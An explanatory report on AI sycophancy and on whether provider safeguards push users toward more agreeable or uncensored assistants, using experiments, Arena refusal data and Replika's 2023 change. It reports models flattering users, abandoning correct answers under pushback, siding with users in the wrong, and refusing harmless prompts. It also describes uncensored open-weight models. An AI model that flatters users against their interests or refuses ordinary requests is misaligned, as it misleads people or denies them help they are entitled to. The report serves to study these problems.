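# Do users leave for more agreeable AI models, and what can one provider's safeguards achieve?

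## What it means to leave an assistant for a more agreeable one

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, draft text and hold conversations using a language model, which the provider trains and can replace at any time. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, put ChatGPT's audience at 900 million people a week by February 2026, and list life advice, job searches, medical guidance and legal matters among the uses of such products. A known fault of these assistants is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Providers have tried to reduce it, and they also restrict romantic conversation, block some requests and set age limits. All of these are safeguards, meaning measures by which a provider limits what its model says or who may use it.

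Suppose a user has spent a year telling an assistant about her plan to leave her job and open a restaurant, and has received praise for the plan every evening. Then the provider changes the model, and she starts getting questions about her savings and the length of the lease. She could put up with the change, complain to the company or in public, or work around it, perhaps with a standing instruction to be encouraging. She could also keep the assistant for office work and use a different one in the evenings, switch to the other one entirely, or stop consulting AI about the restaurant.

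She has lost affirmation, which a user receives when the assistant endorses their beliefs, choices, feelings or relationship with it. She may look for a more agreeable model, one that affirms or complies more than the model it replaces. Because "agreeable" is always a comparison, the same assistant can be the strict option for one person and the lenient option for another. How much good the provider's change does depends on how many people take each of these routes.

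### Exit and voice

The usual names for such responses come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm's product gets worse, a customer can leave (exit) or press the firm to improve it (voice). Loyalty makes customers slower to leave. Managers can tell from exit that something is wrong, but they need voice to learn what it is. Critics pointed out that leaving and complaining are separate decisions, since a customer may do both or neither.

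In Hirschman's terms, the restaurant user's complaint is voice and her move to a rival is exit. Opening a second assistant is a partial exit, and giving up AI is an exit from the whole market. The workaround fits neither category well because she remains a customer and has no reason to complain, yet the safeguard no longer helps her.

Hirschman also thought that easy exit weakens voice. In his example of a declining public school, the parents most alert to quality move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it. Something similar could happen with assistants, because the users who most valued the affirmation have the strongest reason to leave first, and they may be the ones the provider was worried about. A loud protest is also weak evidence of mass departure, since people often protest because they have found no good alternative.

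The analogy with Hirschman's firm is limited because his firm has let its quality slip, so losing customers is a useful warning. A provider that cuts flattery has deliberately made its product less pleasing, and users who leave penalise it for taking care.

This raises the worry of displacement, in which users and the associated harm move from a provider that adds a safeguard to one that lacks it. The size of this effect depends on the departure share, the fraction of a provider's users who move to a less restricted alternative because of the safeguard. Suppose a product has a million users and loses 50,000 in the months after adding a safeguard. If 20,000 would have left anyway, the safeguard drove away 30,000. If 10,000 of those stopped using AI and 5,000 chose an equally careful competitor, the other 15,000 moved to a less restricted alternative. The departure share is therefore 1.5%,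 even though the product lost 5% of its users. Because the departure share counts people rather than harm, it takes a further calculation to find out whether departures cancel the safeguard's benefit.

Many people use several assistants at the same time, known as multi-homing, instead of leaving one entirely. This is easy when a second account is free. They can take sensitive conversations to another assistant while the first provider still counts them as active customers.

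Users may also leave for a model that no company runs for them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses a user's request. A person who runs one at home has no provider to complain to, and no safeguard introduced later will affect that copy.

Users can leave in all these ways when a safeguard is unilateral, meaning that one provider adopts it while competitors are free not to. A common rule is a law, standard or agreement that applies the same safeguard to many providers. It prevents users from leaving in some of these ways, but does little to stop them from switching to a downloaded copy of a model.

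### Why assistants come to agree

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange in which a user asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly answered China. The user offered no fact or argument but said that this did not sound right and asked whether GPT-4 was sure. GPT-4 apologised for the supposed error, changed its answer to India and thanked the user for pointing it out.

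Part of the explanation is how companies build assistants. They first train a base model to predict text, then tune it into an assistant, which is called post-training. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their choices. The assistant is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, those replies will tend to get higher scores.

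Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference for agreeable replies in about 15,000 comparisons from one of the AI company Anthropic's training datasets. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs and biases was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful replies. In a separate test on common misconceptions, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, although on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. The results for explained corrections suggest that an assistant can be honest without being unpopular.

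Training can amplify a slight preference for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. As a simplified example, suppose a model starts out agreeing with users' false claims 30% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing replies get the same score and all correcting replies get the same score, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.6/0.4)^β = 1.5^β, where β is how strongly the developer optimises for the score. With the raters' preferences unchanged, the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 39% at β = 1 and to 59% at β = 3.

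Reward models do not always score agreement above correction. When Shapira and colleagues scored both kinds of reply with public reward models, agreement earned the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on prompts where correction scored higher.

Human approval does not account for all of it either. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, from base model to finished assistant. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. Giving way after an objection, as in the rice example, was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained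 version. A provider that wants to remove both habits therefore has two different problems to solve.

Raters choose between two replies, often to somebody else's question, and don't have to decide whether to use the assistant again, as customers do. Their choices therefore don't yet show what customers do.

### Four things a provider can withhold

Safeguards take different things away from users, and how easily a user can replace the missing thing varies a good deal.

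The mildest thing a user can lose is a flattering tone. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) separates praise from agreement, since a model can contradict someone while calling the question brilliant, or agree without a compliment. The paper counts praise as excessive when it goes beyond what the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability warrant. By that measure, 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Someone who misses compliments can get more of them by changing models, at least on the kinds of task tested, but can often get them back without switching by adding a line of instructions. Users do not welcome every kind of fawning, however. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) links an excited manner with favourable impressions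 of the assistant, but finds no such link for obsequiousness.

An assistant's agreement with a user's beliefs or plans is more serious to lose and more dangerous to provide. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, imagine a user who wants to put all his retirement savings into one cryptocurrency because its price doubled last month. Calling this a great idea would be bad, but also citing his financial expertise and careful attention to markets in earlier chats would be worse, because it would present his own history as a reason for confidence. A provider can change how an assistant responds to users' views without changing its tone. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs that had identical instructions on tone and differed only in how they responded to people's views.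 A provider could likewise keep the warmth and drop the endorsement, and might lose fewer users that way.

An intimate relationship is harder to replace. A companion app is built for ongoing personal, romantic or role-play conversation with an AI character; Replika is one of the best known. Du and colleagues describe how such an app can recall last week's stressful meeting and present it as proof of the user's resilience. A rival can offer an equally warm character on the first day but not the shared past, unless the user carries the old conversations over, and this makes leaving harder. It also means that a user whose companion has changed may feel that the relationship has already ended, and so have less reason to stay.

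Prohibited content is a different case because the user typically knows exactly what the assistant won't provide. If it refuses explicit sexual role-play or help with a crime, the user can quickly check whether another model will comply. Loyalty to a particular assistant probably matters less in these cases. Uncensored models have their clearest appeal here.

Real product changes mix these categories. Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 withheld content, but it also changed a relationship for some users. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a reputation for flattery, offered users praise, agreement and in some cases companionship. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat removed a whole form of conversation, but only for minors. A departure rate from one of these cases can't be applied to another without a reason to think it carries over.

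Measurements of sycophancy need similar care. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways of measuring it in the studies they reviewed. None of those studies asked people whether they perceived the replies as sycophantic. A model can score lower on such a test without any customer noticing, or change its tone in a way that customers resent but the test does not measure.

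### What would prove displacement

The best evidence would come from following the same people before and after a provider introduces a safeguard for some of them, ideally chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest. Researchers would record, with consent, every assistant that each person uses over several months.

Suppose that use of less restricted assistants rises from 10% to 16% among users affected by a safeguard, and from 10% to 13% among other users because the whole market is growing. The safeguard then accounts for three of the six percentage points. This estimate holds only if use would otherwise have risen equally in both groups, and random assignment is the surest way to make that likely. Researchers would also need to know what people do after they move, because someone who opens a companion app to practise Spanish has not moved a harmful activity there.

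A provider could test a safeguard in a randomised trial, but it would see only how people use its own product. Researchers who can observe several products seldom control when a safeguard is introduced. Most arguments about displacement therefore rest on weaker evidence, and some kinds are much weaker than others.

Choice experiments are the closest evidence, because random assignment lets researchers identify what caused a preference. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions with no chatbot, an ordinary one or one prompted to be more sycophantic. Participants then rated the chatbot and indicated whether they would use it again, with a real incentive attached to the answer. The more sycophantic version scored lower on usefulness and enjoyment, and somewhat lower on willingness to reuse it, so it isn't safe to assume that more flattery always attracts more users. But the tasks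 were short, such as dividing money or allocating a portfolio, and no participant had lost a familiar companion or had to find a replacement.

App totals (downloads, active users or revenue) measure what people do outside a laboratory, but they do not track individuals. A rival may grow in the week after a safeguard is introduced because of its own advertising, or because it attracted people who never used the first product. Anyone who uses both products is also counted in both companies' figures. A sudden jump in the rival's totals on the day of the change, with no jump at comparable apps, would be more persuasive than a gradual rise.

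Download counts for open-weight models are even less direct evidence about users. One enthusiast or automated system may download the same file many times, while a single download can supply a website with thousands of visitors. The counts can help in judging how available uncensored models are, but they provide very little evidence of why anyone wanted one.

Forum posts are good evidence of users' motives but poor evidence of how many leave. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o to protest against changes to GPT-4o and its withdrawal. Only 2.32% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. This doesn't show that few users left, because a campaign to bring a model back attracts people who still want it, and those who switched quietly had little reason to post. Among the posts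 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. On Hirschman's account, we would expect this complaint from people who find exit difficult.

Developers' own accounts rank last as evidence, even though no outsider has better records of how use changed, because a company chooses which figures to release. It may want to show that a safeguard did little harm to its business, or that customers forced it to back down. Even a candid company usually can't tell where users went after they left, because its logs show only that their conversations stopped.

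## Experiments on whether people choose the agreeable assistant

Experiments on whether people prefer agreeable chatbots have produced results that seem to conflict. In experiments about personal problems, people tended to prefer the chatbot that took their side. In an experiment about economic decisions, they liked a chatbot slightly less when its instructions made it more supportive. The experiments covered different topics and compared the agreeable chatbot with different alternatives.

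### Taking sides in a personal conflict

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a past conflict from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

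The sycophantic chatbot was realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The researchers also tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

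People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated the quality of its replies 0.46 points (about 9%) higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted its competence and integrity more. They rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to come back with similar questions, a difference of about 13%. These last two figures imply that people with the disapproving chatbot averaged about 4.7 out of 7, above the midpoint, so on average they still leaned towards using it again just after it had criticised them.

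In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the same forum and read a single reply. Each experiment varied whether the reply was sycophantic, along with one other factor. Those who read a sycophantic reply again said they were more likely to return, by 0.83 points in one experiment and 0.96 in the other.

In the first experiment, some replies had a warm, human-like style and others a neutral, machine-like one. Warmth had no significant effect on rated quality or willingness to return, and it did not make disapproval easier to accept. This counts against the idea that a provider could keep its users if its assistant stopped endorsing their actions but stayed friendly. The test was limited, though, because participants read only one reply about somebody else's quarrel. Warmth may matter more after months of conversation.

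In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated their likelihood of returning 0.67 points higher for the same text, a difference about 70% as large as the effect of sycophancy in that experiment. Participants' willingness to return therefore depended both on whether the reply agreed with them and on who they believed had written it.

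Agreement also affected how people meant to behave. After the live chats, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. If users move to a more agreeable assistant, this may therefore also harm people who don't use one.

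Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, though each had used only one version and couldn't compare it with another. A user who changes assistants after a provider reduces sycophancy may likewise believe she has found a fairer adviser and not think of herself as seeking flattery.

The main weakness of these experiments is what they compared the agreeable chatbot with. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and did not include a neutral one, partly because people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. The results could therefore reflect a liking for agreement, a dislike of criticism, or both.

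### Choosing between agreement, neutrality and challenge

One experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* did include a neutral option. The researchers asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person then talked briefly with each of three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. One chatbot affirmed the user's views, another presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the third questioned the user's reasoning.

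All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which tends to affirm users even when not told to. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers therefore had GPT-4o draft a reply and then used a second pass to remove any validating language. To make the challenging chatbot, they added a hidden earlier exchange in which the user appeared to ask for criticism of flaws and contradictions.

The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 273 participants (54.6%), compared with the third expected if all three chatbots had appealed equally. The other 45% preferred to continue with a chatbot that had not taken their side. Based on the paper's test statistic, the other two chatbots were chosen by 125 and 102 participants, so the sycophantic one was chosen more than twice as often as either. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a significant difference.

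People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice, so at least some people recognise the difference when they can compare the two.

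A survey might miss this demand, because people may say that they don't look to AI for understanding and still prefer a chatbot that seems to offer it. In the same project, 228 other participants rated the support they would want in a personal situation. They valued understanding and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI system. In a separate experiment, 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored higher on understanding and recognition, and about the same on practical information.

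Three turns with each chatbot are too few to show whether the appeal of constant agreement wears off, but in the project's longest experiment it did not do so within three weeks. The 1,364 participants were either in a group without AI or discussed personal topics with one of the three kinds of chatbot over 12 sessions. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it at the start than people with the neutral one did, and this feeling also grew faster among them, even though the chatbots kept no memory of earlier sessions.

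### More flattery in economic decisions

In the economic experiment, by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants each worked through ten of 30 tasks, which included estimating a tax bill, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much money to send to a stranger. For each task they said which way they were leaning, and in most cases they discussed the task with a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

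To make the chatbot more sycophantic, the researchers added one sentence to its instructions, telling it to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. This raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 62% to 77%. The chatbot also became more flattering and more agreeable in all 30 tasks.

Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale, and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. Both averages were about 3.5. Overall, 65% wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and the extra sycophancy reduced that share by 1.5 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect on reuse was probably between a fall of about three percentage points and no change, so it is very unlikely that more flattery attracted people. However, the incentive behind this choice was weak, because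 the researchers acted on the answers of only 1% of participants, and those answers affected only the style of one more short chat.

The underlying model mattered more than the flattery. Some chatbots ran on GPT-4o and others on the newer GPT-5.2, and participants did not know which they had. GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher for usefulness and raised the share who wanted the same chatbot again by 5.6 percentage points, almost four times the effect of extra sycophancy. A provider that reduces flattery in the same release as a general improvement might not lose users, but it would have difficulty working out how much the reduction itself had hurt retention.

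People who used the more sycophantic chatbot became more certain of their decisions than people who used the ordinary one, but they did not like their chatbot any better. It also helped them less with tasks that had a correct answer, although this difference was not always statistically significant.

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether competition was pushing commercial models towards more flattery. They sent 60 opening messages, one for each possible leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more flattering version. Average sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but not by a statistically significant amount. At that rate, models would take about ten years to match the more flattering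 version.

This flat trend would be surprising if flattery reliably won customers, because a company can add flattery with a single sentence. But the trend could also be flat because companies hold flattery down while competition pushes it up. The measurement covers only first replies about economic decisions, so a model could have become much more flattering about users' marriages without affecting these scores. In about a quarter of cases, the rating procedure found no arguments on either side. The researchers counted those replies as evenly balanced, which may make models look more alike than they are.

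### A preferred level of sycophancy

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the economist's term for the level beyond which users want no more agreement. On this view, people like some agreement but dislike too much, so an experiment's result depends on which two levels of agreement the researchers compare.

A made-up example shows how this could reconcile the findings. Suppose affirmation runs from 0 to 10, users like a level of 6 best, and their dissatisfaction at any level *s* is (*s* − 6)². A disapproving chatbot at level 1 then scores 25 for dissatisfaction, a neutral one at level 4 scores 4, an ordinary commercial assistant at 6.5 scores 0.25, and an especially flattering one at 8 scores 4. The same people would therefore show a strong preference for agreement in a study that compared the ordinary assistant with the disapproving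 one, and a preference against agreement in a study that compared it with the flattering one.

The real comparisons fit this pattern quite well. The sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chats was about as affirming as commercial models, and people preferred it to disapproval. The ordinary chatbot in the economic experiment was also close to the commercial level, and people slightly preferred it to a more flattering one. Cheng and colleagues measured how often a model endorses the user's actions, while the other team measured the balance of its arguments, so their "commercial levels" are only roughly comparable.

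In this example, a provider whose assistant is near the preferred level can make a modest reduction without adding much dissatisfaction, but larger reductions add far more. Cutting the level from 6.5 to 5 raises dissatisfaction from 0.25 to 1, while a cut to 3 raises dissatisfaction to 9.

No one has yet found how much sycophancy users prefer. Conlon and Schwardmann tested only the ordinary level and a higher one, so their results are equally consistent with users wanting considerably less flattery than they get now, in which case a reduction would be popular. For personal problems, the choice among three chatbots suggests that most people want more affirmation than strict neutrality provides, but it doesn't show how much more.

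The economic experiment also suggests that excessive flattery does a company little harm. Its flattering chatbot was more sycophantic than any of the 54 commercial models, yet it lost only 0.07 points for usefulness. If that holds outside the laboratory, a provider that lost customers to a more flattering competitor could not count on them getting annoyed and coming back.

How much agreement people prefer may also depend on the topic. A person with a tax question has little need to feel understood. In many of the economic tasks, people also earned a bonus for a good answer, which gave them a reason to want accurate advice. People who ask about a family quarrel have no such bonus to earn. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions that involve a person's identity or ego.

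One large experiment suggests that topic doesn't explain everything. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of Meta's open-weight Llama model without knowing which was which. One was the standard version, and another had a description of the user in its instructions. The researchers had further trained the other two on ratings that these participants and others had given AI replies two years earlier. Each participant held four sets of conversations: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial issue and one on their emotional wellbeing.

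People rated the two further-trained versions four to six points out of 100 higher than the standard one. These versions were also more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Their advantage in ratings did not differ significantly between topics, whereas it might have been greatest in the conversations about wellbeing if people liked agreement mainly on personal topics. This evidence is only indirect, because the extra training changed much more than sycophancy and people could raise personal matters in any of the conversations.

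Kirk and colleagues also estimated which conversation features were associated with higher ratings. With the other features and reply length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specificity (concrete, tailored content rather than generalities) with a rating 4.88 points higher. Efforts to build a personal relationship with the user had a smaller positive association.

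The further-trained versions scored about seven points higher on average than the other two. As a rough estimate from these figures, the half-point increase in sycophancy accounts for about one of those points, and a similar increase in specificity accounts for a little over two. The associations may not be causal, but they suggest that people who prefer an agreeable model often do so because of its other qualities. A provider that makes its assistant less agreeable could offset some of the lost popularity by making its answers more specific.

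Differences in what the agreeable assistant was compared with therefore explain much of the apparent conflict between these experiments, but the role of topic remains uncertain. None of them systematically varied both the alternative and the topic. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give the same people several levels of affirmation on both a tax question and a family quarrel.

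### When the model refuses

Unlike a tone the user dislikes, a refusal can leave her without an answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used votes from Chatbot Arena to measure how people react to refusals. Visitors to this public website type a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the one they prefer or declare a tie. Pasch analysed 49,938 comparisons in which the visitor entered a single prompt.

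Pasch separated refusals by the reason the model gave. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because of safety, law or propriety, as when someone asks how to hack a computer. In a technical refusal, it cites a limit on what it can do, such as being unable to look up today's gold price. Pasch separately counted answers that came with a caveat, which were also common. To sort almost 100,000 replies, Pasch labelled 3,500 by hand to train a classifier, which correctly classified about 88% of the labelled replies held back for testing.

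| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Wins in all comparisons | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

Even ordinary answers won only 36% of the time because some comparisons ended in ties. After adjusting for the competing models, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the prompt, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, a technical refusal by 21, and an answer with an ethical caveat by only 7. But a caveat is a poor substitute for a refusal if the answer is dangerous.

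Pasch suggests that the gap between the two kinds of refusal is social: people may accept that a tool has limits but resent a reply that seems to judge their motives. The votes don't include reasons, however, and a simpler explanation is that voters may be reacting to the quality of the other answer rather than to any moral tone. When a model refuses because it can't look up the gold price, a rival that gives a price may well have made it up, so the voter loses little by preferring the refusal. After a refusal on ethical grounds, the rival's answer is often exactly what the voter wanted.

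Ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of replies, so the 37-point penalty for each one works out to a drop of about one percentage point in a typical model's overall win rate. A user who wants help with a restaurant plan might never get a refusal, while someone who wants explicit role-play could get one in every conversation. A provider could therefore lose most of a small group of users while its overall popularity barely changed.

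Voters were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's automatic content filter flagged the prompt and 7% when it did not. Refusals to help with illegal acts won 15% of the time, while refusals of violent or sexual requests won 5% (the sexual category contained 42 cases). About 70% of ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the filter had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Some of those refusals may have been justified, because the filter misses some harmful prompts, but many probably hurt the provider and did little good for anyone.

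The win rate of ethical refusals also varied with their wording. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a win rate nine percentage points higher, and a similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the subject of the prompt went with a gain of 1.6 points. Longer refusals often explain the decision or suggest an alternative, and Pasch recommends both over a stock apology. The study didn't randomize the wording, so longer refusals may have been better received for other reasons. Even with a gain of nine points, a typical ethical refusal would win far less often than an ordinary answer.

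### From a preference to a departure

A company such as OpenAI can test a model on live users, but the experiments described here mostly used paid volunteers whose choices did not affect any assistant they used themselves. The Arena's voters also had no account to give up, so it is difficult to predict from either group's preferences who would leave a product.

Participants in these studies could switch chatbots with a click, and the Arena displayed the rival's answer beside the refusal. Leaving a real product takes more effort, so departures may be rarer than the experiments suggest. They could also be more common, because a user accustomed to praise, like the one with the restaurant plan, would notice right away if it stopped, while someone who never received it may not miss it. A single session can't show which of these differences matters more.

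A vote also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. The 54.6% who chose the sycophantic chatbot include people who could hardly tell the three apart and people who would have been upset to lose it. Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring strength by asking participants how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model. Participants valued the two further-trained versions at 33 and 43 cents a week more than the standard one, less than two dollars a month. The payments were hypothetical, and the models differed in more than sycophancy. For most people, a difference this small would hardly justify the trouble of switching.

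An average can obscure a small number of people who care a great deal about how agreeable an assistant is. If 1 or 2% of users left, these people could account for all of the departures. They may be difficult to identify in advance. None of the personal traits that Cheng and colleagues tested significantly changed the effect of sycophancy on trust or willingness to return.

The experiments also didn't let participants choose to use both chatbots (multi-homing), although someone who preferred the challenging chatbot for its objectivity might still want the sycophantic one after a bad day. People also rated the chatbot before they had made up with their friend or lost the friendship, so they didn't yet know how its advice would turn out. A user who learns over several months that her assistant's encouragement was worthless might change her mind.

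Even within one session, people's stated preferences were poor predictors of their behaviour. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. These measures matched the participant's stated favourite only 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick among four models. Part of the mismatch is due to inconsistency in the stated preferences, since people's ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time. People may also write more to a model because its answers were unsatisfactory.

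Among these experiments, the three-week one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* came closest to measuring departures. About 16% of the people who had a chatbot failed to complete all 12 sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. People whose chatbot kept questioning their decisions were apparently about as willing to continue as people whose chatbot agreed with them. But participants were paid, including a $10 bonus for finishing, and they could not switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

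## Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023

When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, some users had been talking to their chatbots for years, whereas the volunteers in the choice experiments had used theirs for minutes or, at most, weeks. The removal was the first large natural experiment on this question, meaning an event that researchers don't control but can learn from by comparing people before and after it.

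### What Replika sold and what it removed

The San Francisco company Luka launched Replika in 2017. The app gives each user one AI companion to design and talk to. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) describes a long sign-up survey about the user's wishes and mental health, and an animated avatar in a room the user can decorate. Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, reports the company's count of 2 million users, 250,000 of them paying. For $69.99 a year, a subscriber could make the companion a romantic partner and get extras such as voice calls. If every subscriber paid that price, subscriptions brought in about $17.5 million a year.

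Insiders disagree about how much Replika's business depended on sex. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, who by then ran another chatbot company, told Tong that Replika emphasised sexual role-play once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive, said the company had never promised adult content, though she acknowledged that it had briefly run adverts for "NSFW" pictures.

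On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a block on Replika, citing media reports that minors and emotionally fragile people could get sexually inappropriate content from it. At about the same time, Replika companions stopped engaging in erotic role-play with adults in every country. Users who suggested it got replies such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

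The timing suggests that the order prompted the removal, but Kuyda told Tong that neither the Italian ban nor investors had anything to do with it. She said she wanted to set safety standards and draw the line at "PG-13 romance". In The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, she explained that the company didn't yet see a way to make unfiltered conversation safe for everyone. Whatever the motive, the removal was a unilateral safeguard. The Italian order applied only to Replika, and only in Italy, and competitors could still offer what Replika had dropped.

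The Garante fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025 for failings that had little to do with what adults discuss with a companion. According to its press release, Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data by the date of the order, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante also found the checks that Luka added later deficient. A company could in principle correct all these failings and still offer erotic role-play to verified adults. An appeal was pending when the Garante announced the fine, and the app remained banned in Italy in September 2026.

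### Anger on Reddit

Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had designated his Replika companion, Lily Rose, as his wife. After the change, he told Tong that she was "a shell of her former self". Another user compared the update to a lobotomy. Users posted screenshots of their companions rejecting them on Reddit and Facebook and demanded the old version back. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) reports that moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources.

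Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues measured this reaction in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, described in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after two updates, when Replika removed erotic role-play and when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of posts that were negative rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas noted that these are signs in people's language, not clinical assessments.

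The study measures how people reacted, not whether they left. Someone who writes that her companion is gone may have cancelled or may still be paying. The percentages also don't show how many people became unhappy. Suppose a forum had 1,000 posts in the month before a change, 130 of them negative. If the number of other posts stayed at 870 the next month, 533 negative posts would raise the negative share from 13% to 38%. A few hundred users could write those, or a smaller number who post repeatedly.

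Boles reports that the larger jump for Replika fits its focus on intimate relationships. But Replika made its change abruptly, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of product from the effect of how each company introduced its change. The 30 days studied after Replika removed erotic role-play ended before the company restored any of the feature, so these figures can't show whether users' mood recovered once it did.

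Reddit covers only a small part of Replika's audience. Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues report in *I tell him everything that I do* that the main Replika forum had about 80,000 members in 2024. Even if all of them had been users the year before, they would have made up 4% of the 2 million users the company reported, and they were probably more committed than most.

### Where users said they went

Some of the best evidence on where users go comes from *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026), a study of how Reddit users discuss romance with AI. The researchers started with 1.38 million posts from 60 forums, written between 2017 and August 2025, and narrowed them to 3,292 in which people disclosed a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI companion of their own. Software grouped these posts into 28 topics by similarity, and the researchers named each topic after reading a sample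 of its posts.

One topic, with 137 posts, covers the limits of an app's features and migration between platforms. Another, with 123 posts, covers alternatives and comparisons. Together, the two topics make up about 8% of the posts.

The first topic should not be read as 137 departures. Chang and colleagues' sample post for it comes from a user of Paradot, another companion app, who likes that Paradot's avatar starts a chat when the app opens and regrets that Replika's does not. The post doesn't mention erotic role-play. The topic also covers eight years and several apps, so many of its posts have no connection with February 2023.

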